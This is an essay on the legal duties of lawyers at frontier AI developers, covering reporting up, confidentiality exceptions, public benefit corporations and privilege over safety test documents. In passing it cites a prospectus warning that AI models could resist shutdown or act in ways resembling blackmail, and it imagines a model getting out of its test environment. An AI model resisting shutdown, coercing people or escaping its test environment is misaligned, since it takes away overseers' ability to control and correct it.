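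| | Model Rule 1.13(b) | SEC Part 205 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers covered | Anyone representing an organisation | Those who deal with the SEC for the company or give securities-law advice on its filings |
| Evidence | Knowledge of the conduct and the violation | Credible evidence that a material violation is reasonably likely |
| Violations | Breach of a legal duty to the company, or of law for which it may answer | Material breach of securities law or of fiduciary duty, or a similar violation of other law |
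| Injury | Likely and substantial, to the company | No separate requirement |
| Route | Higher authority, if necessary the board | Chief legal officer, then independent directors or the board |
| Enforcer | State disciplinary authorities | SEC |

Under the full test for evidence, a lawyer must report when it would be "unreasonable" for a prudent lawyer "not to conclude" that a violation is reasonably likely. The law professors Cramton and Cohen call this a "troublesome double-negative standard". It lets a lawyer stay silent in some doubtful cases, but fewer than a rule that applies only when the lawyer "knows" of a violation.

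The chief legal officer who receives a report must look into it and tell the lawyer who made it the result. Unless that lawyer reasonably believes the response is appropriate and timely, the lawyer must then report to the audit committee, another committee of outside directors or the full board. The lawyer can skip the executives if telling them would be futile. A junior lawyer satisfies the rule by telling a supervising lawyer. The SEC can fine lawyers who break Part 205 or bar them from practising before it, but investors cannot use Part 205 to sue them.

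Anthropic's lawyers are now subject to these rules. Part 205 covers a company once it files a registration statement for its shares, even before the statement takes effect. Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Google DeepMind's lawyers are in a similar position because its parent, Alphabet, is listed and Part 205 extends to businesses that listed companies control.

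OpenAI is probably not covered yet. It announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), and Altman has since ruled out a listing this year (NPR, *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records*, 2026). The SEC does not treat a confidential draft as a filing, according to *Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act (JOBS Act)*, a note on smaller companies by the law firm Hinshaw. The same reasoning should apply to OpenAI, though neither the company nor the SEC appears to have addressed the point publicly.

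Some facts about model safety are now securities matters for Anthropic. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company's prospectus warns that AI models could try to "resist shutdown" or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". If test results showed that this warning badly understated the problem, a securities lawyer who saw them might have to report up within the company. But Part 205 protects investors, and it may never apply to a lawyer who advises only on the safety framework. The lawyer closest to the evidence about a dangerous model may therefore have a weaker duty to report it than a securities lawyer has.

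### Does serving the company protect the public?

Company lawyers have an argument that the choice of client makes little difference to public safety:

1. The company must obey the law.
2. Releasing an unsafe model breaks the law.
3. A lawyer who knows that the company is about to break the law must take the matter to the board.
4. So a lawyer who serves the company properly also protects the public.

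In a hypothetical release that is dangerous but lawful, a developer's evaluators estimate a 2 percent chance that a model will help someone cause a deadly outbreak within a year. The developer's framework lets the chief executive accept a risk of that size. Staff have followed every step, and the company publishes the estimate truthfully.

The company must still obey the law, but SB 53 sets no level of danger at which a release becomes illegal. It holds the company to its own framework, so a company that promises less can lawfully release models that a stricter framework would block. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to forbidding a dangerous release, because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks.

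A defender of the argument could appeal to older law. Companies that fail to take reasonable care may have to compensate the people they injure, and in its suit against OpenAI, California treats uncontrolled AI testing as a public nuisance. In another suit, advocacy groups allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). If courts accept such claims, dangerous releases will more often be unlawful. But a lawyer deciding today cannot know how the courts will rule, so it is hard to say that the lawyer knows of a violation.

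A lawyer has no duty to report up unless there is a violation. According to the North Carolina comments, business decisions, "including ones entailing serious risk, are not as such in the lawyer's province". They do allow a lawyer to bring any sufficiently important matter to the board in the company's interest. A general counsel could therefore tell the directors about the 2 percent, but would not break Rule 1.13(b) by keeping quiet.

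The argument also depends on the board making the model safer once it hears of a problem. If the framework forbids the release, directors can instead make the release lawful by changing the framework and publishing the new version with a justification. The company would then release the same model to the public, even though the lawyer had done the job properly.

A better reply is that a catastrophe would ruin the company too, so a lawyer who protects the company has good reason to warn of one. This is often true, and it is probably the most useful thing a worried lawyer can tell a board. The argument is weaker for the largest dangers, because a company can lose no more than it owns and its shareholders no more than they invested, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. The company may therefore have good reason to take a risk that is terrible for the public.

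### The General Motors ignition switch

The duty to report up can also fail when a law applies to the problem. In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and could prevent the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The board asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade.

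Valukas's 2014 report describes engineers who treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers, partly because they did not realise that it disabled the airbags. GM's in-house lawyers saw the problem through claims by injured people and bereaved families. From 2010, outside lawyers warned GM's lawyers that a jury might award punitive damages. In 2011 the in-house lawyers prompted an engineering investigation, which made little progress for more than two years while they kept settling cases. Settlements below $5 million did not need the approval of Michael Millikin, the general counsel, who learned of the defect only in February 2014, after GM had decided on the recall.

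GM dismissed 15 employees, including several lawyers. In 2015 it admitted that it had concealed a deadly defect from its regulator and agreed to forfeit $900 million.

It is unclear whether the lawyers broke Rule 1.13(b). Federal law requires a carmaker to notify the regulator within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists. GM's engineers had not made that determination, and the lawyers were waiting for them to do so. The lawyers could therefore say that they knew of deaths and a worrying pattern, but not of a violation. Part 205 probably would not have covered them either, because lawyers who settle crash claims do not usually advise on securities filings. They were still free to tell Millikin what they knew, even if neither rule required it.

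Lawyers at a frontier developer could wait in the same way. A lawyer who needs an evaluator's finding to know whether a release breaches the framework may not act until it arrives, while the evaluator assumes that the legal department is handling the matter. Carmakers at least face a regulator with long experience of recalls and a statutory deadline once they identify a defect.

Millikin later ordered staff to bring every case involving death or serious injury to the general counsel before settlement or trial. This rule dealt with the problem better than a reminder about professional duties would have, because staff didn't have to conclude that GM had broken the law before passing a case on. A developer could adopt a similar rule for certain test results, or for any release that goes ahead against the advice of its safety staff.

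### Companies with a public purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) quotes Anthropic's purpose as being to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The lawyer's client is still the company, but the company exists to pursue its public purpose as well as profit.

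In an ordinary Delaware company, directors have to justify safety spending as good for shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose. A lawyer can therefore tell the board that delaying a release is part of its job even if the delay costs money. Anthropic has warned investors in a filing that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

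However, the statute gives none of these interests priority, and directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, free of personal conflicts and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. A board that discussed the 2 percent risk of an outbreak and went ahead would very likely meet this standard, but its decision would not be informed if it had never heard about the risk. The form therefore helps a lawyer most when executives keep bad news from the directors, which is also a breach of duty to the company and can trigger Rule 1.13(b).

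OpenAI accepted stricter terms when it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Because a nonprofit had controlled the business, the company needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to oppose the change. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can require safeguards or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's rules would permit.

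This brings the client's interest much closer to the public's. A director who let revenue decide a safety question would probably breach a duty to the company, and a lawyer who knew of it might have to report up. But someone has to decide what counts as a safety question. Whether to release a model in October or December is also a commercial decision, and executives could describe it as one. A director may also sincerely believe that releasing a risky model serves the mission, because people would benefit from it or because a less careful rival would otherwise release one first.

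The terms create a difficulty for a lawyer who wants to reach the committee. The Foundation is legally separate from the company that trains and sells the models, so if the lawyer's client is only the company, taking confidential information to a committee of the Foundation's board could count as telling an outsider. The committee is probably still a proper destination for safety matters, since it can halt the company's releases and the comments to Rule 1.13 recognise that the highest authority sometimes lies outside the board. OpenAI could remove the doubt by authorising its lawyers in writing to go to the committee directly.

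Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single special share that elects four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal reports, and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it can replace the directors who could. Those directors owe their duties to Anthropic, not to the Trust, so the Trust affects who hears a lawyer's report but not what the lawyer must report. As a shareholder, the Trust is a constituent of the company and not the lawyer's client, so a lawyer needs the company's authority to give it confidential information. Anthropic's policy of sending the Trust its Risk Reports and the internal criticism provides that authority for those documents, but not necessarily for a lawyer's private warning.

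Critics disagree about whether arrangements like these are too weak or too strong. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the 2026 prospectus, argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter criticise giving guardians of a company's mission power over its investors, and Fried argues that OpenAI's conversion did not solve the problem, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's listing makes a revolt by outside investors less of a worry, since its seven founders control 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, but the Trust's future may therefore depend heavily on them.

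| Arrangement | What it requires or allows | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's public benefit corporation law | Directors balance profit, affected people and the stated purpose | Shareholders with 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |
| OpenAI's 2025 terms | Directors consider only the mission on safety; the Foundation's committee can halt releases | The two attorneys general; the Foundation, by removing directors |
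| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees elect four of seven directors | Anthropic, and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough |

The last column does not include people whom a model might hurt. Delaware's statute expressly states that directors owe them no duty merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. The Trust's enforcement terms, quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, rely partly on investors, whose financial interests the Trust is supposed to balance. At OpenAI, the attorneys general act for the public, but they must first learn of a problem. Bonta's November lawsuit does not depend on proof that OpenAI broke the 2025 terms.

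Anthropic's listing did make it easier for shareholders to sue over the balancing duty. While the company was private, suing required a 2 percent stake, worth about $19 billion at the May 2026 valuation. Now that it is listed, a $2 million stake is enough, which is about 24,000 shares at the offering price of $83. An advocacy group with a rich donor could buy that many. It would generally need to own the shares before the decision it wanted to challenge, and it would still have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that their decision was irrational.

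## When a lawyer may reveal a danger to the public

If a lawyer's warning about a dangerous release fails to persuade the board, the lawyer may want to warn a regulator or the people at risk. The duty of confidentiality usually forbids this. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6* (2024), lawyers may not reveal information relating to their work for a client unless the client consents, permission is implicit in the work, or an exception applies.

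The duty of confidentiality covers more than private conversations. If a lawyer advising on a release receives an evaluator's risk estimate, the lawyer has to keep it confidential, even if the evaluator never asked for legal advice. Legal privilege, which keeps some communications out of evidence, is a separate and narrower rule.

The usual justification for lawyers' confidentiality is that people are more likely to seek legal advice, and so to obey the law, when they know their communications will stay private (preamble to the Model Rules, reprinted in the American Inns of Court's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers*). A developer that trusts its lawyers may show them a bad test result in time for them to stop an unlawful release.

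### The exceptions in the Model Rules

Rule 1.6(b)(1) lets a lawyer reveal what is necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". This applies even if the client committed no crime and did not cause the danger. Until 2002, the exception covered only a client's criminal act, and only if the death or injury was imminent (Flatt, *Disclosing the Danger*, 2020). FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA legal ethics rule underscores lawyers competing obligations* illustrates the change with a hypothetical company that spills plutonium and does nothing about it. Under the old rule, the company's lawyer would have had to stay silent because the plutonium might take years to reach anyone through the groundwater. The current rule permits a warning.

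Under Comment 6 to the rule, harm is "reasonably certain" if it is imminent, or if there is "a present and substantial threat" that someone will suffer it later unless the lawyer acts. The comment's example, which Hierschbiel quotes in *Disclosing Client Confidences* (2011), is a client who has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if people who drink the water face a present and substantial risk of a life-threatening disease.

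The rule uses the word "may", so a lawyer who stays silent faces no discipline. Any disclosure must be limited to what is necessary and made only to people who need to know. Hierschbiel cites a Minnesota lawyer who sent more than 25 letters accusing a client of fraud and murder, among other things. The state's highest court found the letters excessive. A short warning to the state attorney general might be acceptable where a post on social media would not.

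Two further exceptions, Rules 1.6(b)(2) and (3), protect money and property. They apply when a client has used the lawyer's services to commit a crime or fraud that causes, or is reasonably certain to cause, substantial financial injury. A lawyer who unknowingly helped a listed developer hide a known danger from investors might therefore be free to reveal it to protect them. As Flatt points out, the lawyer would in some cases have to reveal it, because only confidentiality overrides the disclosure duty in Rule 4.1, and it no longer does so once an exception applies.

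Rule 1.6(b)(6) allows a lawyer to disclose information when other law or a court order requires it. State frontier AI laws place the duty to report on the developer, so this exception covers a lawyer who files the company's report but is little help to one who wants to report against the company's wishes.

Rule 1.13(c) extends the duty to report up, and it protects the company, not the public. Under the American Bar Association's text, a lawyer may reveal information outside the company only if the board insists on, or fails to address, "clearly a violation of law". The lawyer must also reasonably believe that the violation is reasonably certain to injure the company substantially. The word "clearly" excludes many disputes about safety frameworks. For example, OpenAI and the Midas Project read the same sentence about cyber safeguards in opposite ways, and a lawyer who finds both readings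 plausible cannot call the release a clear violation.

Under Rule 1.13(d), lawyers cannot use this exception if they are investigating an alleged violation for the company or defending it against a claim arising from one. These lawyers often know the most about what went wrong. They can still use the exception for reasonably certain death.

The SEC's Part 205 also lets lawyers for listed companies tell the SEC what is necessary to prevent a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. Whether this permission overrides a stricter state rule is disputed.

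### California's narrower rule

Among the stricter state rules, California's matters most for lawyers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Section 6068(e) of the state's Business and Professions Code requires lawyers to preserve a client's secrets "at every peril to himself or herself". Its one stated exception allows a lawyer to reveal confidential information to prevent a criminal act that the lawyer reasonably believes is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The appeals court judge Perluss (2013) called this exception narrow in *Elijah W. v. Superior Court*.

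If circumstances reasonably allow, the State Bar of California's *Chapter 1. Lawyer-Client Relationship* (2018) requires such a lawyer to first try to persuade the client to stop the crime or prevent the harm, and to tell the client that disclosure is possible. If the client then removes the danger, the lawyer may no longer disclose it. Otherwise the lawyer may warn those who can prevent the harm, sometimes anonymously, and will usually have to stop representing the client afterwards.

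California has no equivalent of Model Rule 1.13(c). If the board insists on breaking the law, the lawyer can keep arguing or resign, but cannot tell outsiders unless the exception for life-threatening crimes applies.

Because the exception requires a crime, it excludes many dangers from AI. California's SB 53 carries civil penalties, so a release that breaks only SB 53 is not a criminal act. Section 387 of the state's Penal Code makes it a crime for companies and managers to fail to disclose some serious concealed dangers. But it covers only dangers that fall within a regulator's authority and create a substantial probability of death or serious harm, and it is unclear which agency, if any, has that authority over a general-purpose AI model.

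California's rule is looser than the national model in one respect. It requires death to be "likely", which on an ordinary reading is a lower standard than "reasonably certain". A California lawyer who knows of a crime with a 60 percent chance of killing someone has a stronger case for revealing it than a lawyer under the national model, who would have to argue that 60 percent is reasonably certain.

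### States that require disclosure

Flatt counts 12 states that require lawyers to disclose some threats to life, 37 that permit it, and one, Massachusetts, with a hybrid rule. In seven of the 12, including Texas and New Jersey, the duty depends on a criminal or fraudulent act. The other five (Florida, Illinois, North Dakota, Tennessee and Washington) don't have this condition.

Illinois uses the same threshold as the Model Rules but replaces "may" with "shall". ISBA (2017), an advisory opinion from the state's bar association, considered whether this rule required a lawyer to tell the court that a client was addicted to heroin and other drugs. It concluded that the addiction alone did not create the duty, because death was too remote and uncertain, but that a history of suicide attempts might change the answer.

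The opinion relies on the Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers, an influential summary by legal scholars and practitioners. The Restatement's factors include how likely the harm is, whether it is irreversible and whether the victims know about it. In one example, which is very close to the problem of AI risk, a manufacturer has unknowingly used a component that creates a slight chance of serious injury in a highly unlikely combination of circumstances. The Restatement concludes that the manufacturer's lawyer may not warn the public.

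A mandatory rule may also have little effect in practice. Flatt found that few lawyers, if any, had faced ethics complaints over hazardous waste, and suggested that this is because the government must clean up any spill it learns of. No comparable agency exists to repair damage caused by AI developers.

A lawyer may also be unsure which state's rule applies. Under Model Rule 8.5, it is generally the rule of the place where the lawyer acted or, if different, where the conduct had its main effect. A lawyer in San Francisco will usually have to follow California's rule, but the main effect of an AI model released worldwide is hard to locate.

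### Spaulding v. Zimmerman

The best-known case about lawyers staying silent about a danger involved a car crash in Minnesota in 1956. David Spaulding, a passenger who was legally a minor, sued the drivers. A doctor hired by the defence examined him and found an aneurysm in his aorta, a bulge that could burst and kill him. Spaulding's own doctors had missed it. The defence lawyers said nothing and settled the case for $6,500. Spaulding learned of the aneurysm two years later, at a medical check for the Army Reserve, and had surgery.

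In 1962 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a decision to set the settlement aside, because a court has to approve a minor's settlement and the defence had not told the judge what it knew. The court did not hold that the lawyers had a duty to warn Spaulding, so the settlement might have stood if he had been an adult.

Under today's Model Rules, the lawyers could warn Spaulding, and the Restatement has an example with almost the same facts. Illinois would probably require them to warn him. In California, they still could not warn him without their client's consent, because an undiagnosed aneurysm is not a criminal act.

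They could have asked for that consent. Roger Cramton and Lori Knowles, who re-examined the case in 1998, concluded that the defence lawyers had apparently never consulted the driver they represented. A developer's lawyer should consult the client. California's comments expressly allow a lawyer to explain why consenting to disclosure may be in the client's interest, even when no exception applies.

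### A 1 percent chance of 1,000 deaths

The defence lawyers in Spaulding's case knew that one person had a specific condition, whereas developers' lawyers are more likely to be aware of a probability of harm. No court or bar committee appears to have applied the confidentiality rules to an AI release, so the analysis below is not settled law.

Suppose a general counsel reads an internal estimate that a planned release has a 1 percent chance of killing 1,000 people within a year. The release is lawful, the safety framework permits it, and the directors have seen the estimate and decided to go ahead. The expected toll is 0.01 × 1,000, or ten deaths. But no death is reasonably certain, because there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies.

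Under Model Rule 1.6(b)(1), the general counsel probably has to stay silent. The best argument for speaking is that Comment 6 requires only a "present and substantial threat", and that a 1 percent chance of mass death is substantial by the standards of aviation or nuclear power. The comment's toxic waste example also concerns people who are at risk of disease but not certain to get it. However, the comment interprets the rule's words "reasonably certain" and cannot replace them, and the Restatement's faulty component example supports silence. A court could distinguish that example because it involves injury to a user rather than 1,000 deaths, but a lawyer who relied on that distinction would risk losing their licence to practise.

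The financial exceptions and California's exception also do not apply, because there is no crime or fraud. Rule 1.13(c) does not apply either, because it requires a clear violation of law and there is none. In Illinois, a lawyer is neither required nor permitted to disclose if the threshold is not met.

The same expected toll can lead to a different answer if the risk is spread out. Suppose a model gives medical advice to a million people, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from it. The expected toll is again ten, but the chance that at least one person dies is now about 99.995 percent. At least one death is then reasonably certain, even though nobody can predict who will die.

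Flatt reasons similarly about climate change. Dividing yearly greenhouse gas emissions by an estimate of 400,000 yearly climate deaths gives one death for roughly every 132,500 tons, so one large coal plant in Georgia would account for about 190 deaths a year. If courts accept such statistical deaths, a lawyer may find it easier to disclose the medical risk than the one that could kill 1,000 people at once, which is odd for a rule meant to protect life. But when Flatt wrote, no state supreme court had applied the rules to greenhouse gas emissions, and the Restatement's example could defeat the argument if many people used the faulty product.

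Small risks also accumulate across releases. If each release had an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, a disaster would become more likely than not after 69 releases. A lawyer who considered each release separately would never find the risk high enough to permit disclosure.

The table covers different probabilities of harm and adds cases that involve crimes. The California column applies if the lawyer has first tried to persuade the company, where that is reasonable.

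| Situation | Model Rules | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent chance of 1,000 deaths, no crime | Probably may not reveal | May not | Probably may not |
| 1 percent, and executives criminally lie to a federal agency about it | Possibly may, under Rule 1.13(c) | May not | May, to prevent the crime |
| 30 percent, no crime | Arguable | May not | Arguable, but a duty if the threshold is met |
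| 60 percent, and the release is itself a crime | Probably may | May | Probably must |
| 95 percent, no crime | May | May not | Must |
| One million people, each with a 1 in 100,000 risk, no crime | Arguable | May not | Arguable, but a duty if the threshold is met |

In the second row, the lie does not allow a California lawyer to reveal the danger, because the crime is still unlikely to kill anyone. Illinois has a separate exception that lets lawyers reveal information to prevent a client's crime.

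The fifth row is less realistic than it looks, because executives who knowingly released a model with a 95 percent chance of killing 1,000 people would very likely be committing a crime, perhaps manslaughter or murder once someone died. California's exception would then apply. The state's rule therefore causes the most trouble when a danger is serious but too uncertain to make the release criminal.

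The timing of the harm matters less than it once did. Under the Model Rules, a lawyer can rely on a present threat of deaths that would come five years later, and California's comments say that the harm need not be imminent. But a long delay gives the company more chances to fix the problem, which makes disclosure harder to justify as necessary. The timing of a warning also depends on how the model is released. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the developer cannot recall it, and a warning may be useful only before release.

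The lawyer also has to check the estimate. In McClure v. Thompson, a 2003 federal appeals case that Hierschbiel discusses, a defence lawyer thought there was a remote possibility that two children his client had abducted were still alive. He had his secretary tell the sheriff anonymously where they were. Both were dead, and prosecutors used the discovery to help convict the client. The court accepted the disclosure under an older version of the rule but called it "a close case". A dissenting judge objected that the lawyer had not asked his client whether the children were alive.

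The decision gives some support to acting on a small chance, but the uncertainty there was about whether the children could still be saved. In the AI example, it is about whether anyone will be in danger at all. A general counsel should at least ask the evaluators how they reached 1 percent and how far off that estimate might be. If the plausible range is 0.1 to 5 percent, the expected toll is between one and 50, and even 5 percent is far from reasonable certainty.

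### Withdrawal

A lawyer who is not allowed to reveal the danger can still refuse to take part. Under Model Rule 1.16, lawyers must withdraw if continuing would make them break the law or the professional rules. A lawyer may also withdraw if the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant or fundamentally disagrees with, which could include lawfully releasing a model with a 1 percent chance of causing mass death. For an in-house lawyer, withdrawing from the company's work altogether means resigning.

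A lawyer who resigns still has a duty of confidentiality. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) states that the duty continues after the lawyer-client relationship ends. The company can hire a replacement, who may never learn why the previous lawyer left. In California, a lawyer who resigns because the board insists on unlawful conduct must make sure the board knows about the resignation, but the public is not informed.

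The comments to Model Rule 4.1 sometimes allow a lawyer to make a "noisy withdrawal", which means giving notice of the withdrawal and disowning an earlier opinion or document. If a lawyer had assured a regulator in writing that a developer followed its framework, and then discovered that the assurance helped conceal a fraud, the lawyer could write that the letter no longer stands. This would not reveal any test results, but a competent regulator would start asking questions. In 2002 the SEC proposed making noisy withdrawals compulsory for some securities lawyers. The profession strongly opposed the proposal, and the SEC never adopted it.

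### The debate over loyalty and disclosure

People have long disputed whether lawyers should have more freedom to speak. Monroe Freedman, who taught legal ethics, gave the best-known defence of secrecy in a 1966 article on criminal defence, *The Three Hardest Questions*. He argued that lawyers cannot defend people without knowing the facts, and that frightened clients will not reveal them without a promise of secrecy. He even argued that a lawyer should let a client testify falsely rather than betray the client's confidence.

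David Luban's *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) opposes extending this argument to companies. A defendant facing prison needs someone to trust, and forcing the lawyer to reveal the defendant's secrets offends human dignity, but a corporation has no such dignity and cannot go to prison. A defender of secrecy can reply that companies learn things only through people. If engineers think the legal department might call a regulator, they may stop sending it bad results, and the lawyers will lose their chance to prevent an unlawful release.

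That reply depends on how people behave, and there is little evidence about this. William Simon, in *The Practice of Justice* (1998), doubts that strict confidentiality makes clients as candid as lawyers suppose, since many clients do not know the rule's details and the rule already has exceptions. Comparing states with different rules offers a rough test, but nobody seems to have shown that companies tell their lawyers less in Illinois than in California. Until someone does, the fear that clients will withhold information is a better argument against a broad duty to report than against a narrow permission to reveal grave dangers.

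Stephen Pepper's 1986 article *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role* defends loyalty on different grounds. It argues that modern law is so complicated that people need lawyers to use their legal freedoms. If lawyers helped only with plans they approved of, the private morals of an unelected profession would limit what citizens could do. On this view, a lawyer who leaks the estimate to stop the 1 percent release, which is lawful, overrules the legislators who decided what developers may do.

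Luban replied the same year that a freedom can be valuable even when a particular use of it is wrong. People constantly refuse to help others do lawful but harmful things, and society would be worse without such refusals. Pepper accepted part of this, allowing lawyers to argue with clients about morality and, in extreme cases, to refuse as conscientious objectors. But refusing to help a client is different from revealing what the client said in confidence, so Luban's argument supports resignation more directly than disclosure.

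Simon would replace fixed rules with wider discretion. Lawyers should do what seems likely to promote justice in the circumstances, considering the law's purposes and whether another institution can deal with the problem. One worry is that two lawyers with the same estimate of a danger would act differently, and that neither is qualified to judge the estimate. Simon answers that judges and prosecutors routinely exercise such discretion. The existing rules also require judgement, since a lawyer has to decide what is "reasonably certain" and "necessary". These replies are persuasive when a danger is concealed and clearly unlawful, but much less so when it is a forecast that experts dispute.

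Gatekeeper theory is concerned with preventing misconduct rather than with the lawyer's conscience. Reinier Kraakman's 1986 article *Gatekeepers* describes outsiders who can stop misconduct by withholding support that the wrongdoer needs, as when an accountant refuses to certify false accounts. Making gatekeepers liable works only when ordinary penalties are too weak, gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to act, and they can detect the misconduct at reasonable cost and block it reliably. Reliable blocking is the hardest condition to meet at a frontier developer, because no general law requires a lawyer's signature before a model's release and a company that dislikes one lawyer's answer can ask another.

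John Coffee's *Gatekeepers* (2006) explains why even real gatekeepers fail. Auditors and other professionals lend a company their reputation, which works only while they have more to lose by approving a lie than by losing a client. Coffee argues that before Enron's collapse, the threat of lawsuits had weakened and auditors had come to depend on consulting fees from the companies they audited. An in-house lawyer depends entirely on one client. Coffee proposed that the SEC require the lawyers who prepare a company's disclosures to certify that they believe the disclosures are accurate.

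Critics object that clients will stop telling the truth to a lawyer who has to certify to the public. Coffee answers that a lawyer preparing a disclosure document is not defending an accused person, and that securities lawyers already give underwriters similar assurances. A developer could also have one lawyer give confidential advice and a second certify to a regulator, with the second lawyer's reporting duty known to everyone from the start. The second lawyer would hear fewer admissions but could insist on seeing the records.

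These writers disagree less about Spaulding than one might expect. Freedman led the drafting of a model code, published in 1980, that allowed lawyers to break confidentiality to prevent imminent danger to life. Their disagreement about how likely the harm must be before a lawyer may reveal it is harder to resolve, and none of their theories gives a numerical threshold.

### Engineers with the same estimate

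The evaluator who calculated the 1 percent may work under a very different code from the lawyer who read it. The US National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority, even if death is not reasonably certain.

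The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, makes the public good the paramount consideration in its 2018 code. Under the code, members must report signs of risks that might cause harm, and if leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. Members should assess the situation carefully before reporting, because misguided reports can also do harm.

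On paper, then, an evaluator has more reason than the general counsel to disclose the estimate, but the lawyer's rules are more strongly enforced. A lawyer who breaks confidentiality can lose the right to practise. Most people who test AI models hold no engineering licence and need not join either society, so they can ignore these codes without risking their livelihood. An evaluator who follows the codes may still face dismissal or a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement, unless a whistleblower law applies.

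## Legal privilege over safety documents

An evaluator's warning that nobody reveals voluntarily can still come out in a lawsuit. American courts let each side demand the other's relevant documents, and regulators can make similar demands. A developer may refuse only on limited grounds, the most important of which is legal privilege.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. A related protection, called work product, covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation, even if they never send them to anyone. Work-product protection is weaker in that an opponent who badly needs the facts in such a document and cannot get them elsewhere may obtain those parts, though hardly ever the lawyer's own analysis.

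Both are rules about evidence and are narrower than a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. If an evaluator copies the general counsel into an email about test results, the duty covers the email, but a court can still order the company to produce it. The privilege belongs to the company, so its management can give it up even if the lawyer objects.

### Facts, advice and routine tests

The leading U.S. case on companies' legal privilege is the Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug maker, learned that a foreign subsidiary had paid officials to win government business. Its general counsel sent managers abroad a questionnaire, and its lawyers interviewed them and about 33 other people. The tax authority then demanded the answers. A lower court had limited the privilege to the "control group", the senior people who decide how to act on legal advice. The Supreme Court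 rejected that limit because junior employees often have the facts a lawyer needs and can get the company into legal trouble. The ruling would also cover an evaluator's answer when a general counsel asks how well a safeguard works so that the company can get legal advice.

The privilege protects what the evaluator told the lawyer, but not the facts themselves. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *In re FirstEnergy Corp* (2025) repeats *Upjohn*'s statement that "a party cannot conceal a fact merely by revealing it to his lawyer". An opponent may not ask what the evaluator told the general counsel, but may ask whether the model got out of its test environment and demand the logs.

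Many documents have both a legal and a business purpose. Courts usually decide whether such a document is privileged by looking at its primary purpose, but they disagree about how strictly to apply that test. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington held, in a case about the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, that legal advice need only be one of the significant purposes of an internal investigation. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, asked which single purpose was primary, though it left open whether the looser test might sometimes apply. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the Ninth Circuit case but dismissed it in 2023 without deciding it. A memo that discusses both whether a release is wise and whether the framework allows it might therefore be privileged in Washington but not in San Francisco.

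FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had a much easier case. Within a week of federal prosecutors implicating it in a bribery scheme, the company and its board had each hired a law firm to investigate. Shareholders argued that the investigations were for business purposes because the company later used the results for business decisions. The appeals court held that both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection applied, based on why FirstEnergy had sought the advice rather than how it later used it.

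Companies write routine safety test reports, such as OpenAI's Capabilities Reports, to help them make decisions about a model, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. Sending such a report to the legal department does not make it privileged. A lawyer's comments on a draft may be privileged, but the company would have to produce the report without them.

### The Capital One breach report

Companies have also tried to protect technical reports by having a law firm commission them. Capital One, an American bank, had a contract under which the security firm Mandiant would respond to cyberattacks. In July 2019 the bank discovered a data breach and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The bank and the law firm then signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same kinds of work on the same payment terms, but Mandiant would now report to the law firm. When customers sued, Capital One claimed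 that Mandiant's report was work product.

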